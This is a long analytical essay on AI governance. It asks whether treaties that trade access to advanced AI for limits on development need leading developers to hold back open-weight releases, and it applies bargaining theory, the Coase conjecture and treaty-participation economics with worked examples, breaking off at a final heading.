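# Whether AI access bargains require leading developers to stop releasing their strongest models openly

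## The access bargain and the claim that it needs restraint

An access bargain is an agreement in which states accept limits on artificial intelligence in return for access to advanced AI. States might cap the size of the models their developers train, or open their data centres to inspectors. In return, they might get use of a powerful model, a supply of chips to run such models, or a share in a joint project. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals since 2023 for treaties and similar agreements on AI risk. They found that the number of proposals was rising, and they list incentives to join, along with audits and verification, among the processes involved in such agreements. Access is one such incentive.

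Unlike an offer of money, an access bargain is weakened if a developer publishes a model of about the same strength for anyone to download, because a state can then get what the bargain offers without signing anything. This is the basis for the claim that an access bargain keeps its value only if the leading developers also commit to open-release restraint, which means promising not to publish the weights of models above a stated threshold.

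### Open weights and hosted access

A trained AI model is stored as a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, often over months and on thousands of specialised chips, until they turn an input such as a question into a useful output such as an answer. Finding the right weights accounts for nearly all the expense. Copying them afterwards costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help.

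A model has open weights when its developer puts its weights online for anyone to download. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses this test to define an "open" model in an explainer published after the White House's October 2023 executive order on AI. The training data and code may stay private, and the licence may restrict what users do, so many open-weight models are not "open source" as programmers use the term. Users can still run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data to change how it behaves. Some users remove the safety features.

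With hosted access, by contrast, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and users send requests through a website or an API, a channel by which one program calls on another. The provider can monitor requests, set prices, limit modification, close accounts and block whole countries. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), records that in January 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all excluded users in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 was available almost everywhere. The power to exclude makes hosted access useful in a negotiation, since nobody can trade something the other side can simply take.

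A developer cannot reverse an open release. It can delete the files from its own page, but not the copies on other people's machines. As CSET puts it, "Once opened, a model cannot later be closed or effectively contained." A licence does little to help, because it restrains only those who respect it or whom a court can reach. The released model does lose its standing as newer models overtake it. A release therefore permanently ends the chance to bargain with access to that particular model, but developers can still bargain with access to its successors if they hold them back.

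### The nuclear model

Most writers who propose an access bargain have the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in mind. It opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970, and now has about 190 member states. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) is a short summary of their obligations. The nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever" or help other states make them. The other states may not receive, make or acquire them, and must place all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

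In return they get technology. Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office, protects an "inalienable right" of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide, *understanding the text of the treaty*, shows that the preamble extends the principle of sharing even to by-products of weapons development, provided the use is peaceful.

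New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* argues that a state's right to the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology depends on its keeping its non-proliferation duties, and that suppliers have duties too. The suppliers' duties matter most for the comparison with AI. Article III restricts parties from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards, so a government that refuses the safeguards cannot simply buy from another treaty member. If any large supplier had been free to export reactors and fuel to any state, the promise of peaceful technology would have given states little reason to accept safeguards. Restraint on open release would serve roughly the same purpose for AI models as the export rule does for uranium.

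The comparison with the nuclear bargain is only rough. A published model is available to everyone at once, whereas a shipment of uranium goes to one buyer, who uses it up. The nuclear bargain also depends on a workable distinction between reactor fuel and bomb material, which inspectors can enforce. In an AI bargain, the model offered as a reward can also be the hazard, since a general-purpose model may draft a hospital's letters and help someone attack the hospital's network. Dennis and colleagues consider sharing AI systems without their security-relevant capabilities, but expect this to be hard and perhaps of limited benefit to recipients.

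### Two versions for AI

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) builds directly on the nuclear precedent and describes four institutions that could grow out of one another. Governments would first regulate the largest training runs at home. An International AI Agency would then harmonise the safety standards, monitor compliance and, like the IAEA, also promote access to the technology. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement, his "NPT for AI", would support the agency by exporting large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips only to states that meet its standards. Finally, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together with private companies.

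The inducement in this scheme is chips, and Belfield has good reasons for choosing them. Each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. Chips also go out of date so fast that a state cannot stockpile them and then break its promises. Focusing on chips also lets Belfield answer critics of the nuclear analogy, who often object that AI is intangible software. He grants that this may be true of the finished model, but not of the training process, which needs enormous and visible facilities. That concession matters here because an open release gives away the finished model.

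Belfield's scheme offers access to models as a benefit only through the allied project. Member states could use the project's model through a central API, or the project could send the weights under guard to licensed bodies in each country, which would adapt the model and offer it to local users. He compares this to an enrichment plant that supplies power stations with low-enriched uranium, and he wants monitoring to stop the licensed bodies from copying the weights onward. These arrangements would be pointless for a model already on the internet, yet Belfield does not ask developers to give up open release. He relies on regulators, who might refuse to authorise the deployment of a risky model, and on the cost of frontier training, which he expects to be too high for any academic or open-source group. But that cost would not stop a rich company from training a model and then publishing it,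 as Meta had already done several times.

Open release would also weaken a bargain over chips to some extent. A state that can download a model doesn't have to train it from scratch, and fine-tuning takes far less computing power. CSET inferred that American chip controls might therefore hinder China less than intended. But a state needs chips to run a free model for millions of people, so open release could also make the chips on offer more attractive. Which effect is larger depends on whether the state wants to train models or to use them.

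Dennis and colleagues define benefit-sharing as efforts to widen and speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. They find that some people support it to promote growth in poorer countries, and others for technological independence or diplomatic advantage. The access bargain serves the diplomatic aim. All states may gain from common safety standards, but each has some temptation to ignore them, and a country with a young AI industry may stay out for fear of harming it. Offering the benefits only to states that join gives them more reason to do so. Dennis and colleagues call such deals "Grand Bargains" and give the example of Atoms for Peace, the American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. They write that an AI equivalent would unite countries committed to safe development and to keeping high-risk frontier models from spreading to non-members. They do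 not spell out what this means for open release, but a published model is available to non-members immediately, so such an alliance could not let its own developers publish models it classed as high-risk.

The report distinguishes three routes by which benefits could travel, and free models threaten them unequally:

- *Resources.* Providers could share computing power, technical talent, data, or knowledge of how to train models. An open release replaces some of the know-how and none of the hardware.
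- *Access.* They could share the use of finished systems, through applications, APIs or open-weight models, with subsidies or lower prices for poorer countries. This is where a free model competes head-on. (That open weights themselves appear on the list points to a different view of them, as a benefit in their own right.)
- *Proceeds.* Companies or governments could pass on part of the money, for instance under a Windfall Clause, a pledge to donate a share of profits above some very high level. No download replaces cash, although free models might shrink the profits there are to share.

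The claim that developers must restrain open releases is therefore strongest when the bargain offers states access to models. A bargain that gave states money or chips instead could still work even if developers released a good deal openly.

Dennis and colleagues come closest to the claim when they warn that benefit-sharing may be redundant if the benefits spread widely and quickly through the market anyway. They point out that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, that API prices were falling, and that most of the world could already use free models near the frontier. That was the position in early 2025, and the gap between free models and the frontier has to be measured again for each generation. Such redundancy is good news for a development agency, since the benefits arrive without its help, but it means a negotiator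 can no longer trade access for limits on AI.

Still, somebody has to pay for the machines and electricity needed to run a freely downloaded model, and about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection. The same report puts the cost of moderate monthly use of a leading hosted model of the time at about 18 dollars, or roughly 9 per cent of monthly GDP per head in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. A subsidised service could be worth having there even if an equally good model were free to download.

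### The claim in four premises

Neither Belfield nor Dennis and colleagues argue that restraint is a precondition of the bargain. The argument that it is runs as follows.

1. States value an offer of access by what it adds to the best they could have without the bargain. Call this addition the access premium.
2. An openly released model close in capability to the one on offer is something they could have without the bargain, so its release removes most of the premium.
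3. The providers can prevent such a release.
4. States will accept limits only if they believe, at the time of signing, that the providers will prevent it.

*Conclusion:* a commitment to open-release restraint is a precondition of an access bargain that works.

The last step is slightly too strong, because the premises require only that states expect no rival free model, and a public commitment is just one reason to expect that. Developers might also keep their best models closed because they earn more that way, or because a law forbids publication. A commitment adds something only where those other reasons seem weak. The second premise is also a matter of degree. A free model that trails by a few months reduces the premium more than one that trails by two years, and "precondition" is too strong if a smaller premium would still persuade some states to sign.

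Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. Premise 1 is a claim from bargaining theory, and one can check it against what governments outside the leading AI countries say they want. Some may care more about independence than about having the strongest model. Premise 2 requires measurements of the lag between open and closed models, and some idea of which tasks the lag affects. Safety experiments are also relevant to Premise 2 because they help determine how capable a model must be before anyone has reason to withhold it.

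The evidence for premise 3 is the conduct of developers and the record of governments. Its weak point is the word "providers", because a company can decide only about its own weights. CSET was already naming DeepSeek in China, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates and Mistral AI in France as sources of capable open models. If any such developer stays outside the commitment and close to the frontier, premise 3 fails even if all the others keep their word.

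Premise 4 concerns trust. Dennis and colleagues expect recipient states to doubt that the provider will keep supplying access. They cite the United Nations target for foreign aid, 0.7 per cent of national income, which only a handful of rich countries have met, and add that a provider could threaten to cut off access once a country depended on it. Premise 4 adds the worry that the provider will supply access but then give everyone else the same thing for nothing. A state that had held back its own AI industry in exchange for access would have made that sacrifice for something its neighbours got free, and it could not recover the lost years.

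Recipients may also distrust the restraint. Dennis and colleagues describe how leading states could put new controls on technology that the market would otherwise have spread, then offer to relax them in return for concessions. From the outside, a pledge to withhold open models followed by an offer of access would look much the same. Proving all four premises would show only that the bargain needs restraint. Models of welfare are needed to judge whether the limits it secures are worth what people lose while they wait for the withheld models.

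## How an access offer loses value when a free model exists

In bargaining theory, a party's outside option is what it could have by refusing a deal. For a state considering an access bargain, the outside option is the best model it could run without signing. The access premium is the offered model's advantage over that model. The state should accept if the premium, added up over the years with later benefits counting for less, is worth more than what it gives up by accepting the limits.

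### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that frontier models improve by 15 points a year on some index of capability, and that the best open-weight model trails them by four months. The offered model then stays 5 points ahead of the free one as both improve. Suppose also that the state values each point of advantage at one unit a year and discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. Permanent access is therefore worth 5 units a year, which has a present value of 5 divided by 0.05, or 100 units. If the state loses 50 units by accepting the limits, it should sign.

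The provider may also start to publish its frontier models, which would end the premium for good. If the yearly hazard of this is 0.5, the premium lasts two years on average and has a 39 per cent chance of ending in the first. A benefit that may stop at any moment can be valued as if it were permanent by adding the hazard to the discount rate. The offer is then worth 5 divided by 0.55, or about 9.1 units. If there is also a yearly hazard of 0.25 that the provider withdraws access, the value falls to 6.25. Both values are well below 50 units, so the state should refuse to pay that much in either case.

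| Risks the state expects | Discount rate plus hazards | Value of the offer | Worth a concession of 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 100 | Yes |
| Open release (0.5 a year) | 0.55 | 9.1 | No |
| Withdrawal of access (0.25 a year) | 0.30 | 16.7 | No |
| Both | 0.80 | 6.25 | No |

The offer is worth exactly 50 when the hazards add up to 0.05 a year, or one such event every twenty years on average. A state considering a concession of that size therefore needs to be very confident in the provider, and a vague statement that the company has no current plans to publish wouldn't be enough.

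The third row shows that even if nobody ever published a frontier model, a state that expected to lose access after about four years would value the offer at only 16.7 units. That figure may be too high, because Dennis and colleagues warn that a sudden withdrawal could leave a state that had planned around the benefits more vulnerable than it was before the deal. If the disruption did 10 units of harm, the offer would be worth about 8.3. A promise not to publish doesn't reduce this risk, and hosted models were in fact withdrawn in 2026.

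The offer's value also depends on how far the free model lags behind. On these numbers, each month of lag is worth 25 units. If the free model trailed by only two months, even a perfectly reliable offer would be worth 50, and the state would have no reason to prefer signing to refusing.

The example's weakest assumption is probably that every point is worth the same. A ministry that wants help translating forms may find the free model good enough, in which case 5 more points are worth nothing to it. But a government might pay far more than 5 units a year for those same points if only the newest model can find the flaws in the software that runs its power grid. Two states with the same outside option could therefore reasonably give opposite answers to the same offer.

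### Limits a state can lift again

The example also treats the concession as a one-time loss that the state can never recover. Suppose instead that the state gives up 2.5 units a year under the limits, which is again worth 50 units today if it continues forever, and that it may lift the limits on the day the premium disappears. The state receives 5 units a year in return, so it comes out ahead for as long as the bargain lasts. A release would only shorten the time during which the state gains, so it has no reason to demand a promise of restraint before signing.

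The case for a commitment rests on the part of the concession that a state can't take back. A government could easily lift a cap on the size of training runs, but engineers who emigrated while it was in force may not return, and inspectors would still know what they had seen inside a data centre. Dennis and colleagues mention conditions that would be even harder to undo, such as a ban on developing competing models or a duty to use only the provider's cloud services.

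A clause that lets states lift their limits after an open release would protect those states well, but it would be bad for safety. The limits would end just as a powerful model became available to everyone, which may be when other countries most want them in place.

### Coase's monopolist

A state that expects a free model soon can wait for it. In the example, where the release has a hazard of 0.5, the state loses about 9.1 units of premium by waiting, whereas it gives up 50 units by signing.

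The economist Ronald Coase, in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972), found the same problem in an ordinary market. He imagined a seller who owns the whole stock of a good that never wears out and asked what price the seller would charge. An article on VoxEU, a website on economics, explains the idea with a monopolist who owns all the land in the United States. One would expect the owner to sell only some of it, at a high price. The Fraser Institute's *Problems of Monopoly* (2023), a chapter of an introduction to Coase's work, gives his reasons for doubting this:

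1. After selling some of the stock at the high price, the monopolist can earn more by selling additional units at a lower one. The earlier buyers have already paid, so the cut costs nothing on those sales.
2. Buyers foresee the cut and put off buying.
3. If the seller can change prices quickly, nobody pays the high price at all, and the first price is already down at the cost of supplying one more unit.

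According to the Coase conjecture, a monopolist selling a durable good competes with its own future sales, because buyers can wait for a lower price. This pushes the price down toward the cost of producing one more copy. The link to AI models is quite close, because copying a set of weights costs almost nothing. If the price of the weights fell to the cost of one more copy, it would be roughly zero, which is the price of an open release.

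Coase's seller cuts the price because each extra sale brings in money, but a developer earns nothing directly from a download. It may still want to publish its model, for instance to attract users in new markets or to weaken a rival that charges for its models, but that depends on the company and can't be deduced from the theory. A government might also promise access while a company in its territory decides whether to release the weights. The government would then need the power to stop the company, as well as the will to keep its own word.

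Coase and later economists found several ways for a seller to escape the problem. The Fraser Institute lists four, and each has a counterpart in an access bargain.

- *Leasing.* The seller rents the good out, and customers can cancel if the price falls. Hosted access is already a kind of lease. If the limits also ended when the premium did, the state would be renting access in the full sense.
- *Making the good less durable.* Models lose their value fairly quickly without anyone planning it.
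- *A money-back guarantee.* The seller pays earlier buyers if it cuts the price later. In the worked example with only the release risk, a promise to pay the state 45 units on the day of a release would raise the offer's value from 9.1 to 50. It would also give the provider a reason not to publish.
- *Committing in advance to future production.* Open-release restraint belongs here, since the developer says beforehand which models it will keep off the market.

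Restraint is only one of several solutions to Coase's problem. A guarantee might work as well if the provider could be trusted to pay.

### Schelling on binding oneself

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is relevant to trust. Schelling, an economist who wrote about bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up options. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, and an enemy who sees this has to take it into account.

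He applied the same idea to promises. The legal right to sue is plainly useful to a company. Being open to lawsuits is useful too, though it sounds like a burden, because it lets the company make promises that others will act on. For example, nobody would lend money to a company that no court could force to repay.

An AI developer negotiating an access bargain may honestly intend to keep its models closed, but the state has to consider what the developer will want in three years, when its rivals have changed and the state has already made its concession. If the developer keeps the freedom to release them openly, the state will value the offer less, even if the developer never uses that freedom. By giving it up, the developer could get more in return for access.

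This is hard to arrange between states. Dennis and colleagues note that international commitments often lack robust enforcement, whereas a domestic court can make a party pay. A provider could partly make up for this by handing over something of value at the start, such as chips or a deposit held by a third country, which the recipient would keep if the provider broke its word.

The provider also has to want the deal. If it agrees not to publish its model, it gives up whatever it would have gained by publishing, so it will agree only if the limits it obtains in return are worth more to it. A government that cares a lot about other countries' training runs might accept that loss, but a company that would lose customers by not publishing may not, unless the government compensates it or forces it to.

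### Models age

Coase's land keeps its value, whereas newer models soon overtake a published one, and the next closed generation can restore the premium. Suppose, in the worked example, that an open release still ends the premium after two years on average, but the provider then brings out a better model and keeps it closed, which restores the premium after another year on average. The state now enjoys the premium about two-thirds of the time, so the offer is worth about 68 units instead of 9.1, and a concession of 50 is worth making without any promise of restraint. The state should sign as long as it expects the premium to return within about 2.2 years.

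The value of 9.1 is therefore based on the assumption of a lasting change of policy, in which the provider publishes each new frontier model as it arrives. A single release does much less damage. A state should want to know whether the provider will keep later models closed, and a promise covering only the model now on offer would give it little assurance of this.

If access is withdrawn for good, a new generation of models does not help the state, because it no longer has access to any model. Adding back the withdrawal hazard of 0.25 reduces the offer's value from 68 units to about 12. When releases are isolated events, the state should worry more about losing its access than about other people getting the model free.

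Economic theory gives some support to the idea that ageing weakens Coase's result. *Depreciation Erodes the Coase Conjecture* (Karp, 1995) studies a monopolist who has almost no power to commit and sells a good that wears out at a steady rate. Buyers keep needing replacements, so the seller always has future sales to protect. The price can still fall to cost, as Coase predicted, but there is also a range of other possible outcomes in which the seller keeps making a profit. Which outcome occurs depends on what buyers expect.

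Commitment still has value in Karp's model. In stable outcomes, where a change in the starting stock doesn't alter where the market settles, the seller never does as well as a monopolist who could commit. Applied to AI, this suggests that a provider known for keeping its newest models closed could maintain some premium without a formal promise, and that a promise could increase it.

Two differences call for caution with this comparison. Karp's goods physically wear out, while a model ages because better ones appear, sometimes from a competitor. Karp also analysed a market with many buyers, and says he had not found an equivalent result for bargaining between two parties, which is what an access negotiation looks like.

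### Buyers with somewhere else to go

Coase's buyers can buy now or wait, but a state with a free model can also walk away and use that instead. *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture* (Board and Pycia, 2014) adds this third choice to Coase's analysis and shows that the seller then charges the monopoly price in every period. This happens because buyers with little to gain leave at once for their alternative. Those who remain value the good highly, so the seller has no reason to cut the price for them.

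*Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) restores part of Coase's conclusion. In its model, either side may be a stubborn type that insists on a fixed price. When such types are varied but very rare, the seller chooses a fairly low price, and the buyer immediately accepts it or takes the outside option.

The two economic models give different prices, but in neither does the buyer hold out for a lower one. If the same is true of AI, a good free model would lead to quick refusals from the states with least to gain, rather than years of haggling. The comparison is imperfect because the outside option in these models is already available, whereas a state has one free AI model today and expects a better one later. The more it expects from the later one, the more it resembles Coase's patient buyer.

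### Why a provider's promise is not sufficient

The provider can promise to hold back only its own models. Suppose that the release hazard of 0.5 in the first version of the example consists of 0.3 from the provider and 0.2 from everyone else. A perfectly credible promise by the provider removes the 0.3 and raises the offer's value from 9.1 to 20 units. That would be enough to secure a concession worth 15 units to the party making it, but not one worth 50. Other developers may also have more reason to publish when the leaders hold back.

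An uncommitted developer also limits the premium even before it releases a new model. If it keeps a free model one month behind the frontier, the premium is 1.25 points and the offer is worth at most 25 units. The provider could therefore have too little to trade even if it keeps all its promises.

### Why it is not always necessary

A provider can also offer things that nobody can download, such as computing power. If it adds computing power worth 60 units to the access worth 9.1, the package is worth about 69, and the state should be willing to give up something worth 50 in return, even though it fully expects an open release. Belfield would use chips this way between countries and also within them, where only companies that accept oversight could gather enough for a frontier training run. He estimates that by 2030 such a run might need tens of millions of leading chips and 5 gigawatts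 of power, about the demand of a city of a million people. He concedes that his schemes would have much less appeal if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made such concentrations of chips unnecessary.

India is probably one country where free models make computing power more attractive. Dennis and colleagues report that its national AI programme, IndiaAI, makes applications built on open-source models a core part of its plans, and those applications need machines to run on. A provider can cut off computing time in its own cloud whenever it likes, which recreates the withdrawal risk, but it can't easily take back chips it has shipped.

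Training and technical support also keep much of their value after an open release, since a published model doesn't come with people who know how to use it. Security help may become more valuable, because attackers can also use a capable free model. But offering security help can give a provider little bargaining power. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States shares data on objects in orbit even with China, because a satellite collision would harm everyone. If a provider wants all countries to have good defences because an attack on one could harm others, it can't convincingly threaten to withhold security help from countries that refuse to sign.

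Developers also don't need to stop open releases if the state gives up very little in the bargain. In the worked example, the state benefits from the bargain as long as it gives up less than 6.25 units, even when it expects both a release and a withdrawal. A country with no prospect of training a frontier model loses almost nothing by promising not to train one, though such a promise adds little to anyone's safety.

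The most valuable promises would come from countries that might otherwise reach the frontier. Besides the United States and China, Dennis and colleagues named France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates in January 2025 as places where companies were trying to do so. Such countries have an industry to lose, so they would give up more by accepting limits. They could also build good models of their own, so access to a provider's model would give them a smaller advantage. Offers to these countries therefore depend most on the provider not releasing its strongest models openly, and are also the most likely to fail even if the provider holds those models back.

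## Free-riding and minimum participation in game theory

A provider's promise covers only its own models, so the lag depends on which developer openly releases a strong model soonest. Suppose three developers hold back their strongest models and a fourth publishes a model four months behind the frontier. The lag is then four months, the same as if the other three had promised nothing. A commitment to restraint therefore lengthens the lag only if the companies that would publish soonest take part.

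### Restraint as a weakest link

For developers that want an access bargain, a longer lag is a public good because they all benefit from it whether or not they helped bring it about. Public goods invite free-riding, since each party would rather let the others contribute. How serious the free-riding becomes depends on how the separate contributions combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three ways they might do so.

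Contributions to a public good usually add up. If a country cuts its carbon emissions by a tonne, the atmosphere holds a tonne less than it otherwise would, whatever other countries do. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much of the good everyone gets. The classic example is a dyke, which protects everyone only as well as its lowest stretch does. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

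The supply of free models is roughly a best-shot good, since a state needs only the best one. That also makes restraint a weakest-link good, because one company that releases a model early undoes the waiting of all the others.

Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions fall short by less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, and by more under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, the total is only as large as the smallest contribution, so nobody can leave the work to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* with players who moved one after another, and the results strongly supported the theory. Moving in turn probably helped, since a player who has seen the first contribution doesn't have to guess what it will be. Developers who must all sign before anyone has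 held back a model don't have that reassurance.

### Barrett's self-enforcing treaties

The economist Scott Barrett studied the ordinary case, in which contributions add up. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce a treaty between states. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider by joining. Barrett used two models, including one in which countries face the same choice repeatedly and can renegotiate. In both, when many countries share the resource, a treaty achieves little more than they would without cooperating.

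Barrett (1995) models ten identical countries in *The economics of international agreements*, a study published by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. Each unit of pollution that any country removes is worth 10 to every country, and the cost of removal rises with the square of the amount removed. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

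| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

The third country gets 4,600 whether it joins or stays out, and Barrett assumes that it joins. A fourth would get 6,200 by staying out but only 5,600 by joining, so the treaty stops at three members. It secures only about 12 per cent of what the ten countries could gain by cooperating fully.

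Members in this model have some power to reward and punish, because they cut more when another country joins and less when one leaves. But in a large group, one departure does the remaining members little harm, so they have reason to reduce their own cuts only slightly, which isn't enough to deter anyone from leaving.

The number three depends on the formula used for costs and benefits. With other formulas, Barrett found treaties with anywhere from no members to every country, although nearly all of a large group of countries would join only when they had little to gain from cooperation. An agreement on open releases would involve perhaps a handful of developers rather than dozens of countries, which removes one reason for his pessimism. The weakest-link rule removes another, because if the quickest releaser defects, every member, including the defector, loses the lag the group had gained.

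### An example with four developers

In an example with invented numbers, developers A, B, C and D would publish models 4, 5, 7 and 10 months behind the frontier. Some outsiders will never sign an agreement, and the quickest of them would publish at 12 months. Each extra month of lag adds 1 to every developer's payoff, for instance by raising the price of hosted access. If a developer holds back, doing so lowers that developer's payoff by 1.5.

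| Who holds back | Lag in months | Gain to every developer, before costs | Net gain to each that holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 0 | – |
| A | 5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 7 | 3 | 1.5 |
| A, B and C | 10 | 6 | 4.5 |
| All four | 12 | 8 | 6.5 |
| B, C and D | 4 | 0 | −1.5 |

If A holds back alone, it gains only one month before B's model appears, which is worth less than what it gives up, so it refuses. If A and B both hold back, they gain 3 each, so both are willing to sign. C then gains by joining them, and so does D. D would get 6 by staying out while the other three hold back, but it gets 6.5 by signing.

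No developer gains by leaving once all four hold back, or by being the first to hold back when nobody else does. Both situations are Nash equilibria, meaning that no party can do better by changing only its own choice. The developers could remain stuck in the second even though all four prefer the first. The weakest-link model in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2011), where participants know only their own costs, also has several equilibria, and letting the participants communicate before they choose can make them better off.

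A single outsider that publishes early limits what developers can gain by holding back, and can prevent an agreement they would otherwise have reached. If one published at 6 months instead of 12, A and B could still gain 2 each by holding back, or 0.5 after costs, but C and D would have no reason to sign. If one published at 5 months, A and B could gain only 1 each at a cost of 1.5, so no agreement would form.

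### When the quickest releaser has the most to lose

The example assumes that every developer loses the same amount by holding back, which is unlikely. Developer A might sell no hosted model and depend on open releases to attract customers to its other products. If A loses 9 by holding back and gains only 8 even from the full agreement, it refuses, and B, C and D can achieve nothing without it.

Economists who study weakest-link goods have long described this position, in which the party with the least interest in the good determines how much of it everyone gets. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*, combined this idea with a treaty model like Barrett's. They found that identical parties don't need an agreement, because they already choose the level that suits them all. Parties with different interests need one, but it fails unless some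 members pay others. With suitable payments, even an agreement that includes everyone can be stable.

A needs a payment of more than 1 to sign. B, C and D would together gain 19.5 from the agreement, so they could easily cover this. In the scheme that Caparrós and Finus analyse, each member first receives what it could get by leaving, and the members then divide whatever remains. Such payments could keep all four developers in the agreement until A's cost of restraint reached 27.5. At that point, A's cost and the other three's combined cost of 4.5 would equal the group's total gain of 32.

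Raising the money could be harder than it looks from the arithmetic. B, C and D would each prefer the other two to pay, although this free-riding problem is much smaller when the bill is 1 rather than 9. A also has reason to exaggerate the cost of restraint, since only A knows the true figure and the others would pay up to 19.5 rather than lose the agreement. A fifth company might build an open model mainly to be paid for withholding it. A government could solve the first problem by paying A, but the other two would remain.

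### What a participation condition can do

A minimum-participation condition makes commitments binding only once named parties, or enough parties, have joined. In the earlier case where each developer gives up 1.5 by holding back, B can safely sign first if the agreement takes effect only when all four have signed. If A never signs, B remains free to publish and has lost nothing, while if everyone signs, B gains 6.5. The condition removes the fear of being the only one to hold back, which was all that kept the developers in the worse equilibrium.

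If the clause required any three of the four to join, B, C and D could bring the agreement into force by themselves, and each would lose 1.5 without gaining any extra lag. A clause that only counts members suits emissions agreements, because cuts by any three countries do some good. A clause on open releases should name the developers that would publish first.

A condition that everyone must join is also more credible for a weakest-link good. Suppose Barrett's ten countries agree that their treaty will lapse unless all of them join. Each country then appears to choose between 20,000 with the treaty and 3,800 without it. But if one refuses, the other nine can still get 16,600 each by going ahead, so they will be tempted to drop the condition. The country that refused would then get 32,600, and because it can foresee this, it has a reason to refuse. In the developers' weakest-link example,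 the others gain nothing by going ahead if A refuses, so A has good reason to believe that they won't.

The condition doesn't help when A would give up 9 by holding back, because A then prefers to publish even if everybody else signs. It only keeps B, C and D from making a useless sacrifice. Naming A in the agreement may even improve A's bargaining position over a payment, since the agreement can't start without it.

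Requiring everyone's consent can cause similar trouble after an agreement has begun. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use technology, decide by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports accusations that Russia used this rule to block updates to the control lists. An agreement on open releases would need frequent updates to its release threshold, and under a consensus rule, a member that regretted signing could block them.

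Some treaties also end automatically depending on how many parties they have. FAO's *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered* gives the example of a plant protection agreement for Southeast Asia and the Pacific, signed by 22 countries. A similar clause for AI developers could free the others to publish if A left. It would deter A from leaving only if A valued the lag more than the release, and it couldn't recall a model A had already published.

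### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known treaty with conditions of this kind is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as CFCs. Barrett (1999) describes protecting the ozone layer, among other problems, as resembling a prisoner's dilemma in its primitive form, or at least having aspects of one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

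Under Article 16, the Montreal Protocol could enter into force only after ratification by at least eleven states or regional organisations that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986 of the chemicals it controlled. A country that ratified early therefore knew it wouldn't have to give up CFCs while most of the world's consumption continued as before. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989.

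Article 4 gave parties one year from the treaty's entry into force to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined, and the parties later banned exports to those countries as well. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer places to buy or sell the chemicals. Every member state of the United Nations eventually joined.

That record shows that a treaty can start with a participation condition and still come to include every country, but not how much of the success came from the condition. The condition operated alongside the trade limits, the arrival of substitutes for CFCs, and a fund, agreed in 1990, to help poorer countries pay for the change. Once the treaty was in force, the condition alone gave a country no reason to join. The trade limits did, by making it worse to stay out, and so did the fund, by making it cheaper to join.

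In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. He considers using trade restrictions to do this, but warns that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. A country that blocks trade usually hurts its own companies too, so the target may doubt that it will carry out the threat.

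Copying the Montreal Protocol's thresholds for AI would be a mistake. Once countries accounting for two-thirds of CFC consumption had joined the treaty, they could already make much of the necessary cut themselves. In AI, companies responsible for two-thirds of global spending could all promise restraint without changing the lag before open release, if the company quickest to release its models openly was not among them.

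The trade limits would also be hard to apply to model weights. Customs officers can stop a shipment of CFCs, but weights cross borders as a file, and the developer gives them away. Parties could more plausibly withhold things an outsider still needs to buy. Belfield's proposed chip agreement would deny advanced chips to countries that don't meet its standards, and a similar rule could apply to countries whose developers publish models above the release threshold. That would have little effect on a country that makes enough of its own chips. A company that publishes models to sell other services abroad might lose more from a ban on those services.

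### Why a developer would want to publish

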